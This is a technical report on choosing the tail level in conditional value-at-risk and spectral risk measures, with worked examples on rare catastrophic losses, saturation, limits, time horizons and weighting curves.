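# Choosing the tail level in conditional value-at-risk and spectral risk measures

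## Losses, tail averages and weighting functions

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is a risk measure, a rule that turns a range of possible losses and their probabilities into a single number. It averages the worst part of the range, so a bank's CVaR at the 95% level is its average loss over the worst 5% of outcomes. Financial mathematicians developed it around 2000 as an improvement on value-at-risk, which J. P. Morgan had proposed in the early 1990s. It has since spread to insurance, engineering and machine learning, and bank regulators use it under the name expected shortfall.

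The level of CVaR is the share of better outcomes that its average leaves out. At level 0, CVaR is the ordinary expected loss. Close to level 1, only the very worst outcome remains. Choosing a level is therefore partly choosing an attitude to risk, and the choice matters most when the worst outcome is a rare catastrophe, such as a reactor meltdown or a disaster caused by advanced AI. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, list 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 as common choices, while Troop, Godin and Yu (2019), in *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR*, give 0.95, 0.99 and 0.999 as typical. Raising the level from 0.90 to 0.999 multiplies the weight on a sufficiently rare disaster by 100.

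### Quantiles and value-at-risk

A loss is a number that measures how bad an outcome is, with larger numbers meaning worse outcomes. A loss distribution assigns a probability to each possible loss. The hypothetical project below has four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Loss | Probability | Chance of a loss no larger | Chance of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing goes wrong | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
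| Minor fault | 10 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Serious accident | 50 | 0.28 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Catastrophe | 1,000 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

The expected loss is 37, and the catastrophe accounts for 20 of it.

We can lay the outcomes along a line of length 1, from best on the left to worst on the right, and give each a stretch as long as its probability. The minor fault runs from 0.40 to 0.70, the serious accident from 0.70 to 0.98, and the catastrophe from 0.98 to 1. The quantile q(u) is the loss at position u on this line, so q(0.5) is 10 and q(0.99) is 1,000. Value-at-risk (VaR) at level α is the quantile q(α), the loss that the project will not exceed with probability at least α.

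At level 0.9 the project's VaR is 50. It would still be 50 if the catastrophe cost 10,000 instead of 1,000, because VaR only marks where the tail begins. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, argue that this makes VaR estimates steadier than CVaR estimates when nobody can model the extreme tail well, and that VaR may then perform better on new data. But they also think VaR can miss the danger in positions such as uncovered options, which carry a very small chance of an extremely high loss.

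### The average beyond the cut-off

CVaR at level α is the average of all the quantiles to the right of α:

CVaR(α) = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ q(u) du, with u running from α to 1.

The stretch from α to 1 has length 1 − α, called the tail fraction. Dividing the total over the tail by this fraction gives the average. At level 0.9, the tail is the worst tenth of the line. The catastrophe fills a length of 0.02 and the serious accident fills the remaining 0.08, so the CVaR is (0.02 × 1,000 + 0.08 × 50) / 0.10 = 240. The next table gives the share of the tail that each outcome fills at four levels, and the resulting CVaR.

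| Level α | Share of loss 0 | Share of loss 10 | Share of loss 50 | Share of loss 1,000 | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 37 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 72 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 240 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1,000 |

At level 0.99, the tail consists entirely of the catastrophic loss, as it does at every level from 0.98 up. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, prove that CVaR equals the maximum loss whenever the worst outcome is more probable than the tail fraction.

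Below that point, CVaR rises continuously with the level, but at a very uneven rate. Its slope is the expected excess of the loss over VaR, divided by (1 − α)². In the project, raising the level from 0.50 to 0.51 adds about 1.3 to CVaR, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.91 adds about 21.

The level can matter much less when losses are normally distributed. CVaR is then the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, roughly 2.06 at level 0.95 and 2.67 at 0.99. Rockafellar and Uryasev used this to show that, for an investor held to a required return, minimising CVaR at any level from 0.5 up gives the same portfolio as minimising variance. With skewed or discrete losses, like the project's, the best choice may depend on the level.

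### Two opposite uses of α

Sources define α differently. Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, uses α for the tail probability, so his 0.05 is what others write as 0.95, and α = 1 gives the expected loss. He also counts profits instead of losses, which puts the worst outcomes in the left tail. Rockafellar and Uryasev at first called the confidence level β and used α for the VaR. In a single article, Sarykalin and colleagues define α as the confidence level and a few pages later give Acerbi's formula with α as the tail probability.

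From here on, α is the share of better outcomes that the average leaves out, so a source's "5% expected shortfall" appears as CVaR at level 0.95. The quickest way to identify the convention in an unfamiliar text is to find the value of α that gives the plain expected loss. If it is 0, the text uses the same convention as this report, and if it is 1, α is the tail fraction.

### When the cut-off falls inside a lump

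The catastrophe in the table is an atom, a single loss with positive probability, here 0.02. The serious accident is a larger atom, with probability 0.28, and the cut-off at level 0.9 falls inside it. CVaR therefore counts only the 0.08 of that probability that lies above the cut-off.

Many texts, including the textbook chapter *Alternative Risk Measures*, use a simpler definition, the expected loss given that the loss is at least as large as VaR. The two definitions agree for a smooth distribution but generally not for a lumpy one. In the project at level 0.9, the condition "at least 50" includes the serious accident's entire probability, so it averages the worst 30% of outcomes instead of the worst 10% and gives 113. The stricter condition "more than 50" leaves only the catastrophe and gives 1,000. The exact value of 240 is a weighted average of VaR and this second figure, 0.8 × 50 + 0.2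 × 1,000. In the draft textbook chapter *Tail Risk Optimization with Discrete Distributions*, Oliveira (2026) works through a similar case, in which the simpler definition gives 20 and the exact CVaR is 30.

The shortcut can also jump when the level changes slightly. In the project it stays at 113 for every level above 0.70 up to 0.98, then jumps to 1,000, so moving the level from 0.98 to 0.981 would raise the measured risk almost ninefold. An arbitrary third decimal place could therefore decide the result. The exact CVaR rises gradually, from 113 at level 0.70 to 240 at 0.90, 430 at 0.95 and 1,000 at 0.98.

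### CVaR as a minimum

Rockafellar and Uryasev found a way to compute CVaR without first locating the cut-off:

CVaR(α) = the minimum over η of η + E[(L − η)⁺] / (1 − α).

Here L is the loss, E is the expected value, and η (eta) can be any number. The term (L − η)⁺ is the amount by which the loss exceeds η, or zero if it does not.

In the formula, η can be thought of as a reserve that the project's owner sets aside in advance. Each unit of loss beyond the reserve costs 1/(1 − α) units, which is 10 at level 0.9. With no reserve, the expected total cost is 10 × 37 = 370. A reserve of 10 lowers it to 320 and a reserve of 50 lowers it to 240, but a reserve of 100 brings it back up to 280. The minimum, 240, is the CVaR, and the reserve that achieves it, 50, is the VaR.

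Raising η by one unit costs one unit for certain and saves 1/(1 − α) units whenever the loss exceeds η. It therefore lowers the expected total cost as long as the chance of a loss above η is greater than 1 − α. In the project, that chance is 0.30 for a reserve just under 50 and 0.02 for a reserve just over it, so at level 0.9 the owner stops at 50.

The original proof covered only smooth distributions. Three years later, Rockafellar and Uryasev extended the formula to distributions with lumps of probability, and neither of the two shortcut averages satisfies this general form. The formula made CVaR practical because software can search for the best decision and the best η at the same time. When the losses come from a finite list of scenarios and depend linearly on the decision, the search becomes a linear programme, which computers can solve well even at large scale.

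### The coherence axioms

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk ought to have, and called a measure with all four coherent. In terms of losses they are:

- Monotonicity: if one option never loses more than another, whatever happens, its risk is no greater.
- Subadditivity: the risk of two losses taken together is no greater than the sum of their separate risks.
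- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every loss by the same positive number multiplies the risk by that number.
- Translation invariance: adding a certain loss to every outcome raises the risk by exactly that amount.

Two independent copies of the project show that VaR is not subadditive. At level 0.97, each copy alone has a VaR of 50. The chance that at least one of them ends in catastrophe is just under 4%, which is more than the 3% tail, so the pair has a VaR of 1,000, ten times the sum of the individual VaRs. CVaR is subadditive here, since the pair has a CVaR of 1,036, less than the sum of the individual CVaRs of about 683 each.

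Some critics question subadditivity because combining risks may add to them. When two banks merge, for example, the failure of one can bring down the other, which might have survived separately. Accepting all four axioms still doesn't determine the tail level, because CVaR is coherent at every level. This includes the two extremes, where it equals the expected loss and the maximum loss.

### From a cut-off to a curve

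CVaR gives no weight to anything left of the cut-off and equal weight to everything right of it. Acerbi (2002), in *Spectral measures of risk*, generalised this to a curve of weights. A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of all the quantiles,

∫ φ(u) q(u) du, with u running from 0 to 1,

and the curve φ is its risk spectrum. The curve has to meet three conditions: it is never negative, it never falls as u moves towards worse outcomes, and the area under it is 1. (In Acerbi's own notation the curve never rises, because the worst outcomes are on the left.)

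Acerbi proved that a measure of this form is coherent exactly when its curve meets the three conditions. The requirement that weights never fall as outcomes get worse comes from subadditivity. Suppose a curve gave some slice of outcomes less weight than the slightly better slice beside it. Take two losses that partly offset each other, so that one is at its larger value where the other is at its smaller. Adding them moves some of the loss from the worse slice to the better one. Since the better slice carries more weight, the measured risk of the combination is greater than the sum of the two separate risks.

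The spectrum of CVaR at level α is zero up to α and 1/(1 − α) above it, so at level 0.9 its height is 10. The serious accident covers a probability of 0.08 above that level, which gives it a weight of 0.08 × 10 = 0.8. The catastrophe covers the remaining 0.02 and has a weight of 0.2, as shown in the 0.9 row of the table above. The weight multiplier is the catastrophe's decision weight divided by its probability, here 0.2 / 0.02 = 10. VaR's spectrum is an infinitely tall spike at α and zero above it, so VaR gives no weight to losses beyond α, though it should.

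The flat spectrum gives no weight to losses outside the tail, so the project's CVaR at level 0.9 would still be 240 if the minor fault cost 40 instead of 10. Acerbi remarks that an investor who cares about such differences needs a spectrum that stays above zero everywhere. Families such as the exponential, power and Wang spectra include curves of this kind. Acerbi says that finance alone provides no natural choice of curve, and that the choice has to depend on the investor's own attitude to risk.

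Insurance mathematicians developed nearly the same idea using distortion functions. A distortion function g converts the probability of a loss at least as bad as a given outcome into a decision weight. It never decreases, with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1. The weight on a single outcome is g of the probability of a loss at least that bad, minus g of the probability of a worse loss. *Mean-Covariance Robust Risk Measurement* (2021) describes the resulting risk measure as the expected loss under a distorted distribution.

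For CVaR, g(p) is p/(1 − α), capped at 1. At level 0.9, it turns the probabilities in the last column of the first table (1.00, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.02) into 1, 1, 1 and 0.2. Subtracting the next value from each, with 0 after the last, gives the weights 0, 0, 0.8 and 0.2 again. In general, φ(u) is the slope of g at 1 − u, so a spectrum that never falls corresponds to a concave g, one that gets flatter as the probability grows. Distortion functions need not be concave, and the one for VaR is a step from 0 to 1. Van Beesten's *Quantifying the degree of risk aversion of spectral risk measures* explains that economists know the same construction from Yaari's dual theory of choice. That theory represents caution by how a person weights the quantiles, whereas expected utility represents it by how they value the outcomes.

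### Every curve is a mixture of levels

Suppose the project's owner averages the expected loss and CVaR at level 0.9. This average is also a spectral measure, and its value is 0.5 × 37 + 0.5 × 240 = 138.5. The measure's curve has height 0.5 up to 0.9 and 5.5 beyond, and its weight multiplier for the catastrophe is 5.5.

Any spectrum can also be converted into a mixture of CVaRs. Each rise of height h in the curve at level α adds CVaR at that level, with a share of h × (1 − α). In the example, the curve starts at a height of 0.5 at level 0, so the expected loss has a share of 0.5. It then rises by 5 at level 0.9, so CVaR at that level has a share of 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. *The Natural Banach Space for Version Independent Risk Measures* (2013) gives this rule for curves in general, including smooth ones, whose mixtures spread over a continuous range of levels. Each spectral measure has only one such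 mixture, as *Uniqueness of Kusuoka Representations* (2012) notes.

The recipe is part of a broader theorem that Shigeo Kusuoka published in 2001 and *Coherence and elicitability* (2013) restates. The theorem covers coherent measures that depend only on the probabilities of the losses, not on which events produce them. Each such measure equals the largest value across some collection of CVaR mixtures. Spectral measures are those that need only one mixture. Apart from a technical continuity condition, they are also the measures for which the combined risk of two losses that always rise and fall together equals the sum of their separate risks.

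Replacing the cut-off with a curve still leaves levels to choose. The owner who takes half of each measure has chosen the levels 0 and 0.9, as well as the equal split. Sarykalin and colleagues recommend mixtures because a mixture spreads the weight over other parts of the distribution, so the result depends less on the extreme tail when that part is poorly modelled.

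## What the level does when the loss is a rare catastrophe

Without its smaller losses, the project in the previous section either suffers a catastrophe and loses C, with probability p, or loses nothing. A dam that either holds or bursts is an example.

### One loss and one probability

On the line of outcomes from best to worst, the catastrophe takes up the last stretch of length p, and the tail the last stretch of length 1 − α. When p is smaller than 1 − α, the catastrophe covers a share p/(1 − α) of the tail and the rest of the tail has a loss of zero, so the average is C × p/(1 − α). When p is 1 − α or more, the catastrophe covers the whole tail and the average is C. One formula covers both cases:

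CVaR(α) = C × min(1, p/(1 − α)).

A loss of 1,000 with a probability of 0.5% has a CVaR of 5 at level 0, 50 at level 0.9, 500 at level 0.99, and 1,000 at level 0.995 and above.

The reserve formula gives the same result. With a reserve η between 0 and C, the expected total cost is η + p(C − η)/(1 − α). This is linear in η, so its minimum is either at η = 0, where the cost is pC/(1 − α), or at η = C, where the cost is C. CVaR is the smaller of the two.

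*Environmental contours and optimal design* (2020) derives this formula for structures whose failure has a fixed cost, and adds the cost of building the structure.

The shortcut definition of CVaR, the average of all losses at least as large as VaR, is least accurate here. When p is below the tail fraction, VaR is zero, so the shortcut gives the expected loss regardless of the level. For the loss of 1,000 at level 0.99, it gives 5 instead of 500. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, compared several definitions and identified one that is coherent for every distribution. The formula above uses that definition.

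### Below saturation

When the catastrophe is rarer than the tail fraction 1 − α, CVaR is the expected loss times 1/(1 − α). This multiplier is 10 at level 0.9, 20 at 0.95, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues, 2026) uses this reduction in a proof about learning from data with rare, very large losses.

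A 1% chance of losing 100 has an expected loss of 1, and a 0.1% chance of losing 2,000 has an expected loss of 2. Their CVaRs are 10 and 20 at level 0.9, and 100 and 200 at level 0.99. Each level multiplies both expected losses by the same number, so the order of the options doesn't change. Someone who picks the smaller CVaR therefore chooses the first option at either level, just as they would by minimizing expected loss. Moving from 0.9 to 0.99 adds no extra aversion to the larger disaster.

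The level starts to matter when an option also has a sure cost. CVaR is translation invariant, so a sure cost is added to it without the multiplier. Suppose a safeguard cuts the probability of a loss of 1,000 from 0.5% to 0.4%. The expected loss falls by 1, so someone who minimises expected loss would pay up to 1 for the safeguard. Someone who minimises CVaR would pay up to 10 at level 0.9 and up to 100 at level 0.99. A higher level therefore raises the amount they would pay for the same reduction in probability, as long as the probability stays below the tail fraction.

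### Saturation

Saturation occurs when the catastrophe fills the whole tail. CVaR then stays the same as p changes, as long as p is at least the tail fraction. At level 0.95, cutting p from 20% to 5% leaves CVaR unchanged, but cutting it from 5% to 4% lowers CVaR by a fifth.

Raising the level can make a decision less safe. Suppose a structure's failure would cost 1,000. The basic design fails with probability 5%. A reinforced design costs 300 more and fails with probability 0.8%.

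| Level α | CVaR of basic design | CVaR of reinforced design | Lower CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 308 | Basic |
| 0.90 | 500 | 380 | Reinforced |
| 0.95 | 1,000 | 460 | Reinforced |
| 0.98 | 1,000 | 700 | Reinforced |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 1,100 | Basic |

The reinforced design has the lower CVaR only between levels 0.86 and about 0.989. A builder who moves from 0.95 to 0.99 out of caution therefore chooses the basic design, which is six times as likely to fail. By 0.99 the basic design's CVaR has already reached its maximum, while the reinforced design's CVaR is still rising because the multiplier on its remaining 0.8% risk keeps growing.

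VaR at level 0.99 would favour the reinforced design here, 300 against 1,000, because its failure probability is below 1%. *Environmental contours and optimal design* assumes that every design costs less than a failure. Under VaR, this assumption ensures that the best design keeps the failure probability within the tail fraction, provided that some design does. It isn't enough under CVaR, where a sufficient condition is that a design within the tail fraction costs at most C × (1 − p/(1 − α)) more than any design outside it, where p is the failure probability of the safer design. In the example, this allows an extra cost of 200, but the reinforced design costs 300.

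Saturation is less complete when catastrophes vary in size. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) gives a toy model in which the loss is zero while some parameter of an AI system, such as the computing power used to train it, stays below a critical value, and is large and variable above that value. At tail levels below the saturation point, the two-outcome formula still holds, with the average catastrophic loss in place of C. At higher levels, the tail contains only the worst catastrophes, and CVaR is their average loss.

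Suppose a catastrophe costs either 500 or 1,500 with equal chance, and the level is 0.99. If the catastrophe's total probability is 2% or more, the larger loss alone fills the 1% tail and CVaR is 1,500. As the probability falls from 2% to 1%, CVaR drops from 1,500 to 1,000, so reducing the probability starts to lower CVaR before the probability reaches the tail fraction of 1%.

Perrier argues that under certain assumptions the losses in the toy model have a Pareto tail, which has no upper bound and thins out slowly as losses grow. If the size of a catastrophe follows a Pareto distribution, CVaR above saturation is the average catastrophic loss times (p/(1 − α))^ξ. The exponent ξ (xi) measures how heavy the tail is and must be below 1, since otherwise CVaR is infinite at every level. Troop and colleagues impose the same condition when they fit such tails to data. With ξ = 0.5, halving the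 catastrophe's probability p lowers CVaR by 29% above saturation, compared with 50% below it. CVaR therefore saturates fully only if there is a largest possible loss, as when the catastrophe is human extinction and every extinction counts the same.

### A level has no force without a limit

Many rules use CVaR as a ceiling: an option is acceptable if its CVaR is at most some limit U. For a single catastrophe, and a limit smaller than C, the formula turns this into a ceiling on the probability:

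p ≤ (1 − α) × U/C.

Only the product of the level and the limit matters, so a stricter level with a looser limit can be the same rule. The rule in each row of the next table allows a catastrophe probability of up to 1 in 10,000.

| Level α | Tail fraction | Limit U as a share of C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 10% |

Level 0.99 is stricter than 0.9, but with a limit of half of C it still allows the catastrophe a probability of 1 in 200. A limit of C or higher allows any probability.

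Anderson, Xu and Zhang, in *Varying Confidence Levels for CVaR Risk Measures and Minimax Limits*, mention the choice between keeping CVaR at level 0.975 below $10,000 and keeping CVaR at level 0.99 below $20,000. If the only possible loss is $1 million, the $10,000 rule allows a probability of just under 1 in 4,000 and the $20,000 rule just under 1 in 5,000, so the rule with the higher limit is slightly stricter. If the only possible loss is $15,000, the $10,000 rule allows a probability of about 1.7% and the $20,000 rule allows any probability. Anderson and colleagues replace a high level with a lower one and reduce the limit to match, which makes calculations more reliable because a sample of outcomes contains few from the extreme tail.

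Another way to state the same rule is to fix the limit and calculate the tail fraction. The buffered probability of exceedance is the tail fraction at which the tail average equals a chosen loss U. *Multi-period Mean-Buffered Probability of Exceedance in Defined Contribution Portfolio Optimization* (2025) applies this measure to pension saving, with a "disaster level" of final wealth as the chosen average, and notes that it is the inverse of CVaR. For a single catastrophe below saturation, the buffered probability equals pC/U. With p at 1 in 10,000 and U at 1% of C, this is 1%, which corresponds to level 0.99. A regulator could therefore debate how bad a tail average to tolerate and then calculate the level.

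### Two sizes of loss

When losses come in more than one size, the level can change which option has the lower CVaR even if no option has a guaranteed loss. Option A has a 0.5% chance of losing 100 and a 10% chance of losing 10. Option B has a 1% chance of losing 100. Otherwise, both lose nothing.

| Level α | CVaR of A | CVaR of B | Lower CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | B |
| 0.90 | 14.5 | 10 | B |
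| 0.945 | 18.2 | 18.2 | Tie |
| 0.95 | 19 | 20 | A |
| 0.99 | 55 | 100 | A |
| 0.995 and above | 100 | 100 | Tie |

At level 0.90, A's tail contains the 0.5% chance of losing 100 and 9.5% of outcomes that lose 10, so its CVaR is (0.5 + 0.95)/0.10 = 14.5. B's tail contains the 1% chance of losing 100 and 9% of outcomes that lose nothing, so its CVaR is 1/0.10 = 10. Raising the level removes losses of 10 from A's tail but only zeros from B's.

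A and B have equal CVaRs at the level 0.945. This is the switching level, where the option with the lower CVaR changes. For a tail fraction s between 1% and 10.5%, A's probability-weighted losses in the tail add up to 0.5 + 10(s − 0.005) and B's add up to 1, so they are equal when s is 0.055. Rockafellar and Uryasev list both 0.90 and 0.95 as common choices, but B has the lower CVaR at 0.90 and A has the lower CVaR at 0.95. An analyst who used either level out of habit would therefore decide between A and B without noticing.

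The switching level also depends on the sizes of the losses. If A's smaller loss were 20 instead of 10, the switching level would be 0.97. If the catastrophic loss were 150 instead of 100, it would be 0.92. If the catastrophic loss were 300, A would also have the smaller expected loss, and B would never have the lower CVaR. Someone comparing A and B can therefore calculate the switching level first, then check whether any reason for choosing a particular level is precise enough to place that level above or below it.

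B is twice as likely as A to end in catastrophe. A's CVaR advantage is largest at level 0.99, where B's CVaR reaches its maximum, and shrinks to zero at 0.995, where A's CVaR reaches the same maximum. At 0.995 and above, CVaR is the same for both, though expected loss and the probability of catastrophe still differ. A spectral measure that gives some weight to the whole distribution can avoid this tie.

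Options can switch in this way only when neither has the lower CVaR at every level. If one loss has a CVaR no higher than another's at every level, it dominates the other under second-order stochastic dominance, a standard test in economics for whether one gamble is less risky than another. *Adjusted Expected Shortfall* (Burzoni, Munari and Wang, 2020) uses this connection to build a rule that sets a separate limit for each level and accepts an option only if its CVaR is within the limit at every level. With limits of 15 at level 0.90 and 60 at level 0.99, A would pass and B would fail, although B has the lower CVaR at 0.90.

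A normally distributed loss with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.125 has a CVaR of about 1.33 at level 0.99, and so does one with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. A rule that uses only this level can't tell them apart. At level 0.9975, their CVaRs are about 1.39 and 1.55, respectively. For a single catastrophe, limiting CVaR at several levels does no more than one of those limits would, because each pair of level and limit sets a ceiling on the catastrophe's probability p, and only the lowest ceiling has any effect.

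### The period

The probability of a catastrophe depends on the period considered, and the same hazard is more likely to strike over a longer one. If the chance of a catastrophe is 0.2% each year, independently of other years, the chance that it happens within 30 years is 1 − 0.998³⁰, about 5.8%. FEMA's *when insurance is required*, from the US flood insurance programme, likewise converts a 1% annual chance of flooding to 26% over a 30-year mortgage.

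At level 0.99, an annual hazard of 0.2% gives a one-year CVaR of 20% of C. Over longer horizons, CVaR reaches C in the sixth year, when the cumulative probability of the catastrophe first exceeds the 1% tail fraction. By 30 years that probability is 5.8%. Halving the annual hazard to 0.1% halves the one-year CVaR, but the 30-year CVaR stays at C because the 30-year probability is still about 3%. An official using this level would therefore see a benefit from the safety programme when judging it year by year, but none when judging it over the whole 30 years.

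The period also affects how strict a limit is. At level 0.99, a limit of 1% of C allows a catastrophe probability of up to 1 in 10,000. If the limit applies to each year, a hazard with that annual probability has about a 0.3% chance of occurring within 30 years. If the limit applies to the 30 years as a whole, the annual probability must be no more than about 1 in 300,000.

A fixed tail level can also lead to inconsistent decisions as new information arrives. Suppose a review is equally likely to find that a plan will certainly lose 10 or that it has a 1% chance of losing 100 and otherwise loses nothing. At level 0.9, the plan's CVaR will be 10 after either finding. Before the review, the plan has a 0.5% chance of losing 100 and a 50% chance of losing 10, so its CVaR is 14.5. If the limit is 12, the owner must reject the plan today, knowing that it will be acceptable after the review whatever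 the finding. *A survey of time consistency of dynamic risk measures* (2016) lists the condition violated here among several consistency conditions that a tail average with a fixed level fails.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) uses a decomposition theorem from Pflug and Pichler that shows how the level would have to change to avoid the conflict. Today's worst 10% of outcomes consists of the 0.5% chance of losing 100 and a 9.5% chance of losing 10. That tail includes 1% of the outcomes that follow a finding of rare catastrophe and 19% of those that follow a finding of certain loss. To agree with today's 14.5, the owner would therefore have to use level 0.99 after the first finding and 0.81 after the second. The two CVaRs are then 100 and 10, and their average with weights of 0.05 and 0.95 is 14.5. The paper builds this into its planning method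 by treating the current level as part of the situation the planner tracks. A fixed level such as 0.9 therefore has to be stated with a starting date as well as a period.

### The level as distrust of the estimates

So far we have assumed that the probabilities are correct and that the level reflects the decision maker's attitude to risk. CVaR can also describe a decision maker who cares only about expected loss but suspects that the estimated probabilities are wrong. Suppose that any outcome may be up to k times as likely as estimated, and that the corrected probabilities still add up to 1. The largest possible expected loss is then CVaR at level 1 − 1/k.

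We find it by raising the probability of the worst outcome as far as the conditions allow, then that of the next worst, and so on until the total reaches 1. The total reaches 1 when the raised outcomes have a combined estimated probability of 1/k, and every better outcome gets probability zero. The result is the plain average over the worst 1/k of outcomes. For option A at level 0.9, k is 10. The chance of losing 100 rises from 0.5% to 5%, the remaining 95% goes to the loss of 10, and the expected loss is 5 + 9.5 = 14.5, as before.

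For a single catastrophe, the probability rises from p to p/(1 − α), capped at 1. Saturation is the point at which the allowed error is large enough to make the catastrophe certain. On this reading, CVaR at level 0.99 allows for an estimate that is up to 100 times too low, so it treats a catastrophe with an estimated probability of 1% as certain.

Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, sets out the general result that every coherent measure is the worst expected loss over some set of alternative probabilities. One reason to consider such a set is reluctance to rely completely on a single model. (Rockafellar prints the bound for CVaR as 1/α, but the article's own definition of α requires 1/(1 − α).) Chow and colleagues prove a version for decisions made in stages, where the errors at successive stages multiply along each possible course of events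 and their product may not exceed 1/(1 − α).

On this reading, choosing the level is partly a question about evidence. Someone who thinks a probability estimate could be three times too low would use level 0.67. If it could be ten times too low, the level is 0.9, and if a hundred times, 0.99. The mathematics converts the factor into a level, but the factor has to come from elsewhere. A forecaster's record on similar events could in principle support one factor over another, whereas no record could show how much a person ought to dislike risk.

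The factor also has to suit the way the estimate was made. If analysts already reported a cautious upper bound of ten times their best guess, level 0.9 multiplies it by ten again. The result also depends on the period the probability covers. If an annual probability of 0.2% is ten times too low, the true figure is 2%, or about 45% over 30 years. Applying level 0.9 to the 30-year probability instead raises it from 5.8% to 58%.

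CVaR can scale up every outcome's probability by at most the same factor, even though engineers may know the frequency of minor faults very well and that of catastrophes hardly at all. A disaster left out of the model has probability zero, which stays zero when multiplied by any factor, so missing scenarios need a remedy other than a higher α.

The correction can also go too far, since it lets the probabilities of all the better outcomes drop to zero. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) considers a milder form in which each probability must stay above a fixed share of its estimate. The worst expected loss is then a weighted average of the ordinary expected loss and CVaR. The project owner in the previous section, who gave equal weight to the expected loss and CVaR at level 0.9, is in effect assuming that the true probability of each outcome is between 0.5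 and 5.5 times its estimate.

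## Replacing the cut-off with a curve of weights

At level 0.99, CVaR gives the same value, 500, to a 1% chance of losing 500 and a 0.5% chance of losing 1,000. It also gives the same value to a 1% chance of a catastrophe and a 20% chance of the same catastrophe. A risk spectrum that rises gradually towards the worst outcomes can distinguish the risks in each pair. Dowd and Cotter (2007), in *Exponential Spectral Risk Measures*, argue for such curves because CVaR suits only people who are risk-neutral within the tail.

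### Four families of curves

For a single catastrophe with loss C and probability p, a spectral measure equals C × g(p), where g is the distortion function. As p goes to zero, the weight multiplier g(p)/p approaches φ(1), the height of the spectrum at the worst outcome.

- **Exponential spectrum.** φ(u) = k e^(−k(1−u)) / (1 − e^(−k)), which gives g(p) = (1 − e^(−kp)) / (1 − e^(−k)). The weight falls by a constant factor with each step away from the worst outcome. With k = 70 it halves about every percentage point.
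- **Power spectrum.** This has two versions. For γ above 1, φ(u) = γu^(γ−1) and g(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^γ. When γ is a whole number, this is the chance that the catastrophe happens at least once in γ independent tries, so the measure is the expected worst loss in γ tries. For γ below 1, φ(u) = γ(1 − u)^(γ−1) and g(p) = p^γ.
- **Wang transform.** g(p) = N(N⁻¹(p) + λ), where N is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It is named after the actuary Shaun Wang. For a normally distributed loss, it gives the mean plus λ standard deviations. Researchers have fitted λ to market prices.
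- **Mixture.** Half expected loss and half CVaR at level 0.99 gives g(p) = 0.5p + 0.5 × min(1, 100p).

The table compares these curves with CVaR at 0.99. With these parameters, every curve except CVaR's gives about half of its total weight to a catastrophe with a probability of 1%.

| Weighting | Weight at p = 0.1% | Weight at p = 1% | Weight at p = 5% | Multiplier as p goes to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
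| CVaR at 0.99 | 10% | 100% | 100% | 100 |
| Half expected loss, half CVaR at 0.99 | 5.05% | 50.5% | 52.5% | 50.5 |
| Exponential, k = 70 | 6.8% | 50.3% | 97.0% | 70 |
| Power, γ = 70 | 6.8% | 50.5% | 97.2% | 70 |
| Wang, λ = 2.34 | 22.7% | 50.5% | 75.7% | No limit |
| Power, γ = 0.15 | 35.5% | 50.1% | 63.8% | No limit |

The exponential curve and the power curve with γ = 70 are almost identical here. The other curves match them at 1%, but at 0.1% the weight ranges from 5% to 35%.

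The difference grows as p shrinks. For a catastrophe with a probability of one in a million, the multiplier is about 70 under the exponential curve, 7,900 under the Wang transform and 126,000 under the power curve with γ = 0.15. That power curve gives the event almost 13% of the total weight, and making the event ten times rarer lowers the measured risk by only 29%. If the level represents distrust of the estimates, a curve with no limit on its multiplier allows for the estimated probability being too low by any factor.

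The curves also differ on the two gambles at the start of this section. With k = 70, the exponential measure is about 252 for the 1% chance of losing 500 and 295 for the 0.5% chance of losing 1,000. The mixture gives 252.5 for both because its weights, like CVaR's, are flat within the tail. Dowd, Cotter and Sorwar (2008), in *Spectral Risk Measures*, therefore require the curve to rise strictly everywhere, which excludes both CVaR and the mixture.

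### Above the saturation point

The mixture responds to changes in probability even where CVaR has saturated. For a loss of 1,000, the mixture is 600 at a probability of 20%, 525 at 5% and 505 at 1%. A safeguard that cuts the probability from 5% to 1% is therefore worth 20 under the mixture but nothing under CVaR at 0.99.

That is less than the 40 that someone who minimises expected loss would pay. Above 1%, the CVaR half of the mixture contributes a constant 500, so a reduction in probability counts only half as much as it would under expected loss alone. Below 1%, it counts 50.5 times as much as it would under expected loss alone. The mixture therefore replaces the flat stretch with a gentle slope but keeps the sharp bend at the cut-off.

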